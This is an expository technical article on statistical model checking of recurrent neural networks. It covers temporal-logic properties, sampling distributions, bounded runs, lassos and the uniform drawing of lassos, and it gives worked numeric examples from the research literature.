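# Statistical model checking of recurrent neural networks, and what is lost by stopping at the first counterexample

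## What it means to check a recurrent network by sampling its runs

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. Engineers use such networks to predict text, classify sequences and control machines. Checking one means finding out whether its behaviour has a given property, such as closing every bracket it opens. One way to do this is statistical model checking, which runs the network many times on randomly drawn sequences, tests each run against the property, and draws a conclusion from the tally. The running and testing are easy, but the conclusion needs more care because it depends on how the sequences were drawn and when the sampling stopped.

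### The network

The network's memory is a list of k numbers called the hidden state. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) define a network by the number k, a starting state h₀, an update function f and an output function g. When the network reads the t-th symbol, xₜ, its state changes from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Their networks are classifiers, so g maps the final state to 1 (accept the string) or 0 (reject it).

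A next-character predictor has the same parts but a different g. Its alphabet might have 30 symbols: the 26 lower-case letters, a space, a full stop and two brackets. After each symbol, g turns the hidden state into 30 probabilities that add up to 1, one for each possible next symbol. If the network has just read "the ca", it might give "t" a probability of 0.3, "r" a probability of 0.2, and a closing bracket a probability close to 0. To generate text, a program draws a symbol at random according to these probabilities, feeds it back to the network as the next input, and repeats this with the new probabilities.

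After training, f and g are fixed, so the same string always leads to the same hidden state, and only the choice of symbols is random. The hidden state is also the network's only record of the past. Closing a bracket that the network opened sixty characters ago depends on the k numbers in that state still holding some information about the bracket after sixty updates, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will.

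### Runs and temporal logic

Model checking comes from hardware and software verification. It works on a mathematical model of the system, usually a transition system. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) defines a transition system as a finite set of states, including an initial state, with a relation that determines which states can follow each state and a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state. In a labelled transition system, every step also carries a symbol. A run (many papers write "trace") is a sequence of states and symbols that begins in the initial state and takes only permitted steps.

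For the predictor, the states are hidden states, the symbols are characters, and a basic fact might be "the last character was an opening bracket". The string "(a)" gives a run with four states, h₀ to h₃, and three symbols between them. The definition requires a finite set of states, but a hidden state can be any vector of k real numbers, so the predictor does not fit the definition exactly.

Many properties concern the order of events along a run. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977, is a compact notation for them. Its formulas combine basic facts using "and", "or" and "not", along with operators that refer to later points of the run. Four of these operators are enough here.

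| Operator | Written | True at a point of the run if | Example about text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | X a | a is true one step later | The next character is a space |
| Until | a U b | b is true now or later, and a is true at every step before that | Every character is a letter until a full stop comes |
| Eventually | F a | a is true now or at some later step | A full stop comes sooner or later |
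| Always | G a | a is true now and at every later step | The text never contains a bracket |

"Until" is stricter here than in everyday English, because "letter until full stop" is false if the full stop never comes, however many letters go by. "Next" and "until" are the only temporal operators needed, since "eventually a" means "true until a", and "always a" means "not eventually not a".

The operators become more useful when combined. For example, "every opening bracket is later closed" is written G(open → F close), which means that whenever an opening bracket appears, a closing bracket appears at some later point. The finished text "a (b) c (d" violates this at its second opening bracket. The text "((a)" satisfies it, though, because the same closing bracket comes after both opening brackets. Khmelnitsky and colleagues accept the same gap in their example about XML, a document format built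 from paired opening and closing tags. Their property requires that a matching closing tag eventually follow each opening tag, but the numbers of the two may still differ. So a network could satisfy the formula on every run and still produce unbalanced brackets. Linear temporal logic cannot express balance to unlimited depth, and anyone reading a result has to remember which formula the checker tested.

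### Exhaustive search and where it breaks down

Model checking means deciding whether every run of a transition system satisfies a given formula and, if not, producing a counterexample, which is a run that violates the formula. Counterexamples are a good part of the method's appeal because an engineer can replay one step by step and see where the system went wrong.

The first model-checking algorithms enumerated all the reachable states. For linear temporal logic, as Gaudel and colleagues explain, the running time grows exponentially with the length of the formula but only linearly with the number of states. Formulas are usually short, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system, a problem known as state explosion.

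Grosu and Smolka, in *Quantitative Model Checking*, use the dining philosophers to show how soon exhaustive search becomes impractical. In this textbook puzzle, processes sit round a table, share one fork with each neighbour, and need two forks to eat. If they all pick up their right fork at once, none can proceed. An exhaustive search for this deadlock took under two seconds with eight philosophers and more than twenty hours with sixteen, and it ran out of memory with twenty.

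A recurrent network is much harder to check exhaustively than twenty dining philosophers. Its states are vectors of real numbers, so they can't be listed and checked one by one. Enumerating the inputs instead is also impractical, because there are too many. With 30 symbols, there are 30²⁰ strings of twenty characters, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. A computer testing a billion of them every second would need about eleven trillion years, and each further character multiplies the number of strings by 30.

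There is also a theoretical obstacle. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version of Rice's theorem, a classic result about computer programs, for recurrent networks. A property is extensional if, loosely, it depends on what function the network computes and not on how the network computes it. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether the network has a given extensional property, unless the property is trivial (true of all recurrent networks or of none).

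This probably matters less in practice than it sounds, because the number of states would make an exhaustive search impractical even if the theorem were false. A network on a real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many states and the search would finish in principle. But a hidden state of 128 numbers at 32 bits each has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values. Most of them may never occur in any run, and there is no easy way to know in advance which ones do.

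Exact checking is still possible in restricted settings. Khmelnitsky and colleagues mention a complete and fully automatic procedure for agents that run on recurrent networks. It converts the problem into one about feed-forward networks, which have no memory, but it works only for properties determined by a bounded number of steps at the start of the run.

### Sampling as the alternative

Sampling tests only some of the network's possible runs. A program sets the network to h₀, draws a sequence at random, and records the run. It scores the run 1 if it violates the property and 0 if not, then resets the network and repeats the process with a new sequence.

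Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, treat each such simulation as a Bernoulli trial, a yes-or-no experiment with a fixed probability of each outcome. The violation rate q is the probability that a randomly drawn run violates the property. Legay and Delahaye use the satisfaction rate, p = 1 − q. Both rates depend on the sampling distribution, the probabilities with which the program draws its runs. The same network might violate a property on 1% of runs when the strings come from English prose and on 40% when they are random characters.

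Statistical model checking requires little more than the ability to run the system and observe enough of each run to test the property. Nobody has to list the states or understand the update function, and Legay and Delahaye note that the running time does not depend on the size of the state space. The method can therefore be applied to systems with infinitely many states and to systems whose workings are hidden. *Statistical Model Checking*, a page in the documentation of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, similarly describes sampling as particularly useful on very large models, where normal model checking is infeasible.

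Each trial of a recurrent network has to end with a verdict in finite time. The property "a full stop comes sooner or later" may not allow this, because no finite text can refute it. The next character might always be a full stop. In practice, the checker sets a maximum length, say 200 characters, and counts a text that reaches it without a full stop as a violation. This replaces the original property with a slightly stronger one.

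The other condition is that the system must be purely probabilistic, meaning that every choice has a definite probability. A next-character predictor meets this condition when it generates its own text, since its tables supply the probabilities. A classifier reads whatever strings it is given and doesn't specify how likely each one is, so the person doing the check has to supply a distribution over strings before q is defined.

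Sampling gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof, and Legay and Delahaye warn that the number of runs grows very large when the answer has to be highly accurate.

The method comes from two lines of work in the early 2000s. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons proposed verifying stochastic systems by simulation and hypothesis testing. In *Monte Carlo model checking* (2005), Grosu and Smolka applied random sampling to concurrent systems, whose models leave choices open without assigning them probabilities. Their algorithm stops at the first counterexample. Around 2020, researchers applied sampling to recurrent networks, among them Khmelnitsky and colleagues for classifiers, and Vengertsev and Sherman for networks that predict characters, in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte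 Carlo Techniques* (2020).

### Does a violation exist, and how often do violations occur?

A tally of violating and clean runs can answer two questions. The existence question is whether the network has any run that violates the property. The rate question is how large the violation rate q is. Classical model checking deals only with existence, and a yes-or-no answer is right for a protocol that must never deadlock. Sampling can address both, but they need different procedures.

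One counterexample proves that a violation exists, so further sampling adds nothing to that question, but no number of clean runs can prove that there are no violations. If q is one in a thousand, a batch of 100 runs will contain no violation about 90% of the time, even though the network is faulty. Sampling will also never find a violating run that has probability zero under the sampling distribution, however long it continues. It therefore gives evidence only about whether q is above zero, which is a narrower question than whether a violation exists.

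To estimate how often a property fails, the program has to keep sampling after the first counterexample, which is only one observation. Grosu and Smolka tested the dining philosophers problem in two modes. In decision mode, where sampling stops at the first counterexample or after a fixed number of runs without one, the program found a deadlock on the third run with four philosophers and on the seventh with eight, so the verdict for both systems was that the property fails. In estimation mode, where sampling continues in order to measure the rate, about 36% of runs deadlocked with four philosophers and about 19% with eight. The smaller system fails nearly twice as often, but the verdicts alone don't show this difference. Estimating the rates took 6,169 runs for four philosophers and 3,593 for eight.

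Whether to ask if a violation exists or how often violations occur depends on the network. For a classifier that must never accept a malformed string, existence is an open question, and finding one wrongly accepted string is useful. A next-character predictor that generates its own text usually gives every symbol a probability above zero, so it can produce any string, including one that opens a bracket and never closes it within the length limit. Unclosed strings are therefore known to be possible before any runs are sampled, but they could make up a third of the output or a billionth of it. Many generators, however, discard the unlikely symbols at each step. Some strings then become impossible, and existence is an open question again.

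## Turning the network into a transition system and writing the properties

Before a program can classify a run as violating or satisfying a property, someone must define the network's states, the steps it can take, and which runs violate the property. Researchers have done this for recurrent networks in two main ways. One treats the network as a transition system and tests temporal formulas along its runs. The other treats it as the set of strings it accepts and compares that set with the strings a specification allows.

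### The network as a transition system

The choice depends largely on what the output function g returns. *Extracting Automata from RNNs using Queries and Counterexamples* calls a network an "RNN-acceptor" if g returns yes or no for each state, and a "language-model RNN" if g returns probabilities for the next symbol. Vengertsev and Sherman modelled their next-character predictors as labelled transition systems.

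In such a model of the 30-symbol predictor, each state is a pair (h, a), where h is the hidden state and a is the last character. Reading the character b leads to the state (f(h, b), b). The state includes h because h determines the probabilities of everything that can come next. It also includes a because h isn't guaranteed to record the last character, so without a, the state might not show whether that character was an opening bracket.

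Each state has thirty outgoing transitions if the generator can draw any character, but ten if it draws only from the ten most likely characters. Changing the generator's settings can therefore change the transition system, even when the trained network stays the same.

Vengertsev and Sherman sort what they check into state predicates, state safety properties and temporal safety properties, and write them in linear temporal logic. In the usual sense of these terms, a state predicate is a yes-or-no test on a single state. A state safety property requires a state predicate to hold in every state of the run. A temporal safety property relates different points of the run, and a finite stretch of text is enough to show any violation. The table illustrates the categories with formulas for the bracket-writing predictor, where P(b) is the probability the network gives to b as the next character.

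| Kind | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| State predicate | open | The last character was an opening bracket |
| State predicate | max P ≥ 0.05 | At least one next character has a probability of 5% or more |
| State safety | G(max P ≥ 0.05) | The network never becomes so unsure that no character reaches 5% |
| State safety | G(space → P(space) ≤ 0.01) | After a space, a second space never has a probability above 1% |
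| Temporal safety | G(stop → X space) | A space follows every full stop |
| Temporal safety | G(open → F≤40 close) | A closing bracket follows every opening bracket within 40 characters |

The operator F≤40 means "now or at some point in the next 40 steps". It is shorthand for a long formula built from "next" and "or".

A state property can need much less sampling than a temporal one to find a fault, because it can check the network's probabilities before the fault appears in any text. Suppose the network gives a second space a probability of 2% after every space. The state property in the fourth row fails the first time a run contains a space, because the program can read the 2% directly from g. The similar temporal property G(space → X ¬space), which forbids a second space right after a space, fails only when the generator draws that second space, which takes about 50 spaces on average.

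State predicates can also test the memory, for example whether the seventeenth number in h exceeds 0.99. Two networks could give identical probabilities after every text and still differ on this test, so it isn't an extensional property. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* counts robustness against small changes of input as extensional, so its undecidability theorem applies to robustness but not directly to the memory test, which may still be hard to decide.

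### The network as a set of accepted strings

Khmelnitsky and colleagues write a classifier as R = (k, f, h₀, g), the four parts introduced earlier. The language of R, written L(R), is the set of all finite strings that R accepts.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues write the specification as a deterministic finite automaton A, which has a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a set F of final states, and a function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol. A accepts a string if reading it leads from q₀ to a final state, and L(A) is the set of strings it accepts. They assume that the temporal formula has already been translated into such an automaton. Checking the network R then means checking that L(R) ⊆ L(A), which holds if A accepts every string that R accepts.

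The property requires inclusion between the two languages rather than equality, because equality would mean that some finite automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues expect to be rare in practice. Inclusion is easier to satisfy, but checking it can only reveal strings that the network wrongly accepts. A network that rejects everything passes every such check, because the empty set is a subset of any language.

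To find wrongly rejected strings, the checker can start from an automaton for the strings that R must accept, use its complement as the specification, and swap the 0s and 1s in R's output. The inclusion then requires that every string the original network rejects is one it was allowed to reject. A useful specification will probably need both checks.

In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine use an equivalent condition, that the set of strings the network accepts and the property forbids is empty. Their procedure learns an approximation of this set without first building a separate automaton for the network.

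The XML property from the previous section shows what a specification automaton looks like. Suppose there are only two tag names, "book" and "author". The automaton's state records which names are pending, meaning that they have an opening tag with no matching closing tag after it. This gives four states: none pending, "book" pending, "author" pending, and both pending. An opening tag adds its name to the pending set, and a closing tag removes it. The only final state is "none pending". With n tag names there are 2ⁿ states, so ten names require 1,024.

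Khmelnitsky and colleagues give `<book><author></author></book>` as a string the automaton accepts and `<book><author></book>` as one it rejects. On the rejected string, the automaton takes these steps.

| Tag read | Pending afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | none |
| `<book>` | book |
| `<author>` | book, author |
| `</book>` | author |

The string ends with "author" pending, so the specification forbids it. The program feeds the same three tags to R, which passes through h₁, h₂ and h₃. If g(h₃) = 1, R has accepted a forbidden string, so the program has found a counterexample. If g(h₃) = 0, R has correctly rejected the string and the run counts as clean.

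The property is weak. Its automaton accepts `<book><author></book></author>`, where the tags close in the wrong order, because it tracks only which tag names are pending, not the order in which they opened.

### How a monitor reaches a verdict

A monitor is an automaton that reads a run alongside the system. For the property G(stop → X space), it needs three states, "normal", "waiting" and "failed". It begins in "normal" and moves to "waiting" when it reads a full stop. From "waiting", a space takes it back to "normal", and any other character takes it to "failed", where it stays.

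On the text "it is.so on", the monitor stays in "normal" for the first five characters, moves to "waiting" at the full stop, and moves to "failed" at the "s". The program can stop there and score the run 1, since no continuation can put back the missing space. The monitor does one table lookup per character, which is negligible next to the network's update, where multiplying a 128-number hidden state by its weight matrix alone takes 16,384 multiplications.

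When a text ends in a full stop, the monitor finishes in "waiting", and the formula requires a space at a step that does not exist. In the usual version of temporal logic for finite runs, "next a" is false at the last position, so every text that properly ends with a full stop would violate the property. A weaker "next", which is true if there is no next step, avoids this. Choosing the wrong operator could produce a violation rate near 100% for a network with perfect punctuation.

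Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, base their property language on finite-run temporal logic because the inputs and outputs of a recurrent network are finite sequences. Each specification has a condition φ on the input sequence, a condition ψ on the output sequence, and an upper limit on the input's length. They use the same specification for both qualitative and quantitative questions. The qualitative question is whether every input that satisfies φ leads to an output that satisfies ψ. The quantitative question is how probable ψ is, given φ.

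### Why "eventually" can stay undecided

The monitor for full stops could give its verdict early because G(stop → X space) is a safety property. Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite point, and no later text can undo it. A liveness property, such as "a full stop eventually comes", requires something good to happen but sets no deadline. A finite piece of text can satisfy it but can't refute it.

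"Every opening bracket is later closed" is harder still, because no finite beginning settles whether it holds as long as the text may continue. After "a (b", a closing bracket could follow and every later bracket could be closed too, or the text could continue forever without a closing bracket. After "a (b)", another bracket could be opened and never closed.

This applies only to unfinished runs. A string given to a classifier has a last symbol, so the XML monitor always reaches a definite verdict. A predictor's text is finished only if the network can end it, for example with an end-of-text symbol. If the program cuts the text off at 200 characters, the run is unfinished, and the program needs a rule for brackets that are still open.

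Counting such a run as a violation, as the previous section did, can greatly affect the measured rate. Suppose the network has opened a bracket and closes it with a probability of 2% at each following character, independently of everything else. The probability that the bracket is still open after n characters is 0.98ⁿ, which is 36% for n = 50, 13% for n = 100 and 1.8% for n = 200. If the text went on forever, the network would close the bracket with probability one. The true violation rate of the original property is therefore zero, and all three figures depend on the cut-off as much as on the network. A violation rate for an "eventually" property means little without the length limit. Reporting undecided runs separately from runs that broke the property outright also helps.

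Proofs of liveness also need a ranking function, which proofs of safety don't. This function assigns each state a number that keeps falling until the required event happens, and since the number can't fall forever, the event must happen. *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant* describes a method for verifying arbitrary properties in linear temporal logic by using a neural network to represent both a ranking function and an inductive invariant. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the initial state and that no step leaves, so if it contains no bad state, the system never reaches one. Random runs supply neither a ranking function nor an invariant, so a sampling program needs another way to draw conclusions about infinite behaviour.

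### Lassos

In a finite system, a finite run can represent an infinite one if it ends by returning to a state it has already visited. Such a run is called a lasso because it has a straight stem followed by a loop. What the system can do next depends only on its current state, so once it has gone round the loop, it can go round it forever.

Suppose a small text generator is in state s after reading "(", and reading "ab" returns it to s. The run "(ab" is then a lasso, so the generator can produce "(ababab…" forever without closing the bracket. This three-character run refutes the liveness property that every open bracket is eventually closed, which no finite text could refute by itself. The monitor must also return to its earlier state, with the bracket still pending, so both the system state and the monitor state must match.

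*Uniform Monte-Carlo Model Checking* (Oudinet, Denise and colleagues, 2011) describes Grosu and Smolka's algorithm as a random search for lassos in the model combined with a Büchi automaton for the property. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite string if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading the string. In the standard construction, the automaton accepts the runs that violate the property, so a lasso with an accepting state in its loop is a counterexample.

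A recurrent network can read lasso-shaped input. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) trained networks on ultimately periodic strings, which have a finite beginning followed by a block that repeats forever, to test whether the networks could generalise to languages of infinite strings defined by temporal formulas. But the hidden state has to repeat, and a repeating input does not imply that it will.

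For example, suppose a toy network reads only brackets and its memory is a single number h, which starts at 0. An opening bracket changes h to (h + 1)/2, and a closing bracket changes it to 2h − 1. After one, two and three unclosed brackets, h is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. After n unclosed brackets, h is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so h records their number exactly. If the network reads opening brackets forever, the run violates "every opening bracket is later closed", but no lasso can represent this violation because h rises at every step and never returns to an earlier value.

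Computers have limited precision, so in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic h rounds to exactly 1 at the 25th unclosed bracket. Another opening bracket leaves h at 1, and so does a closing bracket, since 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The program therefore has a lasso that does not exist in exact arithmetic. It also has a fault, because it can never count back down after 25 unclosed brackets.

In a larger network reading varied text, an exact repeat of a hidden state usually takes too long to wait for. As a rough model, suppose that each step lands on one of N hidden states at random with equal probability. The first repeat then takes about 1.25√N steps on average. Even if the network used only 2⁶⁴ of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states that a hidden state of 128 numbers could take, this would be more than five billion characters. Real networks don't visit states so evenly, and one that keeps reading the same few characters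 may settle into a loop much sooner. Still, an algorithm that ends each run at a repeated state has no practical limit on how long a run could take.

### Bounded runs, quantised states and finite abstractions

The simplest remedy is to give up on lassos and stop every run at a fixed length. This leaves the network unchanged, and any safety violation it finds is real. However, it changes the meaning of "eventually" and misses faults beyond the limit. If the checker of the toy network stops at 20 characters, it will never find the failure at 25 brackets, however many runs it draws. Raising the limit proportionally increases the computation each run needs.

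Another remedy is to quantise the hidden state, treating nearby values as the same. Weiss (2021) describes such a method, published by Omlin and Giles in 1996. It divides each dimension of the hidden state into q equal portions, which splits the space into cells. The method then explores the cells and determines the transitions out of each one from the first hidden state it reached there. Because there are finitely many cells, every long enough run must repeat one, so lassos can be found again.

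Some of them are false, though. If the toy network's range from 0 to 1 is divided into four equal portions, no unclosed brackets (h = 0) and one unclosed bracket (h = 0.5) have cells to themselves, but two unclosed brackets (h = 0.75) and every larger number share the top cell. The program first reaches that cell with two brackets open, so it records that a closing bracket always leads from there to the cell for one. Starting with one bracket open, the sequence "(()" then seems to return the network to where it began, but each pass actually leaves one more bracket open. A finer division only postpones the error, and it produces a huge number of cells in high dimensions. Dividing each of k dimensions into q portions makes qᵏ cells, which is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 128 dimensions cut in half. The program stores only the cells it visits, but there may be very many of those too.

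Quantising is one way of building a finite abstraction, a finite automaton that stands in for the network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes that earlier extraction methods broadly all partitioned the state space and explored it, and differed mainly in how they chose the partition. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) instead starts by building a prefix tree from sample strings. This is an automaton that branches wherever two strings in the sample differ and accepts nothing outside the sample. The tree has no loops until the method merges states, which it does if both accept or both reject and the network's hidden vectors for them are close. How close they must be is a judgement, and a bad merge creates the same kind of false loop as a cell that is too large.

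An abstraction makes exhaustive model checking possible again, but the result is then about the automaton, not the network. There are two ways to apply the result to the network. One is to use an over-approximation, which is an automaton that accepts at least every string the network accepts. If this automaton has no violations, neither does the network, but it is difficult to guarantee that an automaton over-approximates a real network. The other way is to replay each suspected counterexample on the network, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues do, and discard it if the network does not confirm it. Replay removes false alarms, but it can't find violations that are missing from the automaton. Extraction can still be very informative. The 2017 paper reports networks that had 100% accuracy on training and test data but had not learned the intended language, and its method produced strings that they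 misclassified.

Bounded runs are usually the sensible choice for plain sampling, and they fit Vengertsev and Sherman's setup best. They report the share of the network's computations that sampling had to examine, which requires a finite total. Bounded runs would provide that total. A finite abstraction would too, but its lassos aren't needed for the safety properties that Vengertsev and Sherman check. The total must also be small enough for a computer to count, which suggests short runs or few possible next characters, because the 30-symbol predictor has 810,000 possible texts of four characters and 729 million of six.

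## Choosing how runs are drawn

The violation rate q is the probability that a randomly drawn run violates the property. The network and the property determine which runs are violations, but the sampling distribution determines how likely each run is to be drawn, so q is undefined until someone chooses that distribution.

### Taking every transition with equal probability

Grosu and Smolka draw runs by a random walk from a randomly chosen initial state. At a state with m outgoing transitions, the walk takes each with probability 1/m, so the probability of a run is the product of these probabilities. The walk ends at the first repeated state, so every run is a lasso.

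They illustrate this with a four-state automaton. State 1 leads to itself or to state 2, state 2 leads to 3 or 4, state 3 leads to 1 or 4, and state 4 leads only to itself. The automaton has four lassos, one of which violates the property.

| Lasso | Every transition equally likely | Every lasso equally likely | State 1 repeats 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.9 |
| 1, 2, 4, 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
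| 1, 2, 3, 1 (violation) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.025 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.025 |

The random walk gives q = 1/8, while weighting the lassos equally gives q = 1/4. In the last column, which is for a hypothetical system that usually stays in state 1, q is only 1/40. Grosu and Smolka acknowledge that their walk may give lassos probabilities that don't match how the system actually behaves.

The value of p_Z in this example depends on which paper's definition is used. *Quantitative Model Checking* defines it as the probability of a clean lasso, which is 7/8, while Grosu and Smolka (2005), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Process Algebra*, define it as the probability of a violating lasso, which is 1/8.

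The random walk also depends on how the modeller writes the automaton. Suppose the loop at state 1 can carry either of two symbols, and the modeller enters it as two transitions. The walk now takes the loop with probability 2/3, and q falls to 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, even though the system can visit the same states as before. Grosu and Smolka mention choosing uniformly among successor states instead, which would keep q at 1/8.

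In the 30-symbol predictor, a random walk picks each character with probability 1/30 and ignores the probabilities the network assigns, so almost all the text it produces is gibberish. The resulting q measures how easily an uninformed search finds a violation. This is useful when the aim is to find one, but q isn't the rate at which the network fails in use.

### Random words

A classifier needs whole strings, so someone also has to decide how long they are. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use a termination probability, here called t. Before each letter, the program stops with probability t. Otherwise it draws a letter from fixed letter probabilities, which are equal by default. The probability of drawing the word w = a₁…aₙ is

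P(w) = P(a₁) × … × P(aₙ) × (1 − t)ⁿ × t.

A word's expected length is 1/t − 1, and the variance is (1 − t)/t². With t = 0.1, the mean length is nine letters, but the standard deviation is about 9.5 and one word in ten is empty. Lowering t makes long words more common, though the most likely length is always zero.

Both the letter probabilities and the lengths can change q a lot. Take a classifier that accepts every word over the letters a and b, and the property "never two b's in a row". Of the eight three-letter words, three violate it: abb, bba and bbb. If the letters are equally likely, each word has probability 1/8, so q is 3/8, or 37.5%. If b has probability 0.1, the probabilities are:

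| Word | Letters equally likely | b has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| abb | 0.125 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| bba | 0.125 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| bbb | 0.125 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| Total (q) | 0.375 | 0.019 |

The rate falls from 37.5% to 1.9%, about a twentieth, with no change to the classifier or the property.

The length can also vary while the letters stay equally likely. With t = 0.25, the average length is still three, but q is about 29%, because many of the words have fewer than two letters and can't violate the property. With t = 0.01, the average length is 99 and q is about 94%, because a long word has many more places where two b's can be adjacent.

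A rate from random words therefore measures how often the classifier wrongly accepts a string from this particular source. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network ε-approximately correct if the total probability, under P, of the words it wrongly accepts is below ε. Whether a network meets this standard can depend on the choice of letters and t.

How the random words relate to the training data also matters. In one set of experiments, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained networks to imitate randomly generated automata, using words drawn the same way as those in the check. This makes the check somewhat favourable to the network, because the test words resemble its training data.

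For their contact-tracing experiments, they trained seven networks to recognise contact sequences, which are lists of people who met one another in a possible order in time. The valid sequences in the training data contained between 5 and 15 people, and the networks averaged 99% accuracy on similar test data. The specification was looser than the training task, as it only required each person in the list to have met the next at some time. Random sampling still found a wrongly accepted sequence for every network, in about 1.5 seconds or less. Five of these seven sequences were shorter than 5 or longer than 15, so sampling exposed faults on sequences unlike those used to measure accuracy. Neither result measures how many people a contact-tracing app would wrongly alert.

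### The network's own output probabilities

A next-character predictor already defines a distribution over texts, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities the predictor assigned to its characters as they were drawn. Grosu and Smolka describe the same construction for Markov chains, which are systems whose transitions have known probabilities, and note that it requires little change to their algorithm.

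With this distribution, q is the probability that a text generated by the network violates the property. Anyone who plans to publish or act on the network's output usually wants to know this probability.

But the distribution also depends on the generator's settings. A common one is the temperature T. The generator raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network always assigns probability 0.9 to *a* and 0.1 to *b*. At T = 1 these probabilities are unchanged, and the probability q that a three-letter text contains two *b*'s in a row is 1.9%. At T = 2 the odds of *a* against *b* fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so *b* has probability 0.25 and q rises to 10.9%. At T = 0.5 the odds rise to 81:1 and q falls to 0.03%.

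Many generators continue text that a user has typed, so their runs start from the hidden state produced by that text rather than from h₀. For these generators, q also depends on which opening texts the checker uses and how often. A network might reliably close brackets when it starts from h₀ but fail when the user's text already contains three open ones.

### Inputs from real use

For a classifier in service, we often want to know how many of the inputs it receives are misclassified. This can't be calculated from a formula for P(w), because nobody knows the exact probability of each input. The checker can instead log real inputs and draw strings from the log at random.

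Drawing strings from a log measures the failure rate on that log, which may differ from next year's rate. The program can only draw strings that are in the log, and if the network fails once in a million uses, a log of 10,000 strings might easily contain no input that makes it fail. The strings may also be related, for example if one user sends hundreds of similar messages. Drawing at random from the whole log makes the draws independent, but it doesn't make the log more representative.

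Real inputs can also be hard to get. Khmelnitsky and colleagues wanted contact sequences from tracing apps, but privacy restrictions limit access to that data, so they used public records of people's interactions in places such as hospitals and schools.

A classifier that must withstand deliberate attacks is a harder case, because an attacker searches for the inputs that fail. A low failure rate on ordinary inputs gives little assurance if one wrongly accepted string is enough to cause damage.

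### Giving every lasso the same chance

When the aim is to find violations, a random walk can be a very poor search. Oudinet and colleagues show this with an automaton whose states form a row, s₀, s₁, and so on up to sₘ. At each state before the last, the walk either returns to s₀, which ends the lasso, or moves on to the next state. From sₘ it can only return. To draw the lasso that passes through every state, the walk must move forward m times in succession, which has a probability of 1/2ᵐ. For m = 20 this is about one in a million, and for m = 100 it is about one in 10³⁰. (Oudinet and colleagues write q where m stands here. Their q describes the size of the automaton and has nothing to do with the violation rate.)

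Oudinet and colleagues fix this by drawing every lasso with the same probability. Each state from which the walk can return gives one lasso, so there are m + 1 lassos and each should have probability 1/(m + 1). They give 1/m, a small error that doesn't affect their argument. For m = 20, the long lasso now turns up about once in 21 draws.

To draw lassos uniformly, a program has to weight each transition by the number of lassos that lie beyond it. In the four-state automaton from earlier, which Oudinet and colleagues also use, one lasso from state 1 takes the loop and three go through state 2, so the program takes the loop with probability 1/4 and moves to state 2 with probability 3/4. From state 2, two lassos go through state 3 and one goes through state 4, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. From state 3, one lasso goes each way, so each probability is 1/2. The violating lasso therefore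 has probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the other three lassos also have probability 1/4 each.

The program computes these counts by working backwards from the ends of the lassos. It first searches the whole graph and marks the back edges, which are transitions that return to a state already on the current search path. In the graphs that the method can handle, a lasso ends at the first back edge it takes. Let f_u(k) be the number of ways to finish a lasso from state u in exactly k steps. Then f_u(1) is the number of back edges leaving u. For larger k, f_u(k) is the sum of f_v(k − 1) over all states v that u leads to by other transitions. For state 1 of the example, this gives one lasso of length 1, two of length 3 and one of length 4. Oudinet and colleagues also add an artificial starting state where the program can wait before a shorter lasso, so that all lassos take the same total number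 of steps and the program can draw from them together.

Another test of the method used a row of states. In every state except the last, the action a could either loop back to the same state or lead to the next one. The last state had only a loop without a. The property was that a happens infinitely often, so only the lasso that reached the last state violated it. This automaton has exactly as many lassos as states, so with 100 states, uniform sampling draws the violating lasso with probability 1/100, compared with 1/2⁹⁹ for a random walk.

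| States | Lassos drawn before the violation | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 0.38 seconds | 49 MiB |
| 1,000 | 680 | 546 seconds | 50 MiB |

These figures are averages over three runs, after Oudinet and colleagues discarded the two extreme values out of five. The random walk did not find the violation in two billion lassos. But with ten times as many states, uniform drawing needed about ten times as many lassos, and each took about 150 times as long. This fits their analysis, in which the time to draw a lasso grows slightly faster than the product of the number of states and the lasso's length. They chose the automaton because it is hard for random walks, and they say the method still needs testing on more realistic examples.

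Uniform drawing also helps in deciding when to stop, because it sets a minimum for q if at least one lasso violates the property. In a model with 1,000 lassos, that minimum is 1/1,000. With a random walk, the minimum is usually unknown.

The main restriction is that Oudinet and colleagues' method applies only to reducible graphs, where every loop has one point of entry. Well-structured programs have such graphs, but programs with several threads often don't. The method is limited in this way because an efficient algorithm for counting the simple loops of an arbitrary graph would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

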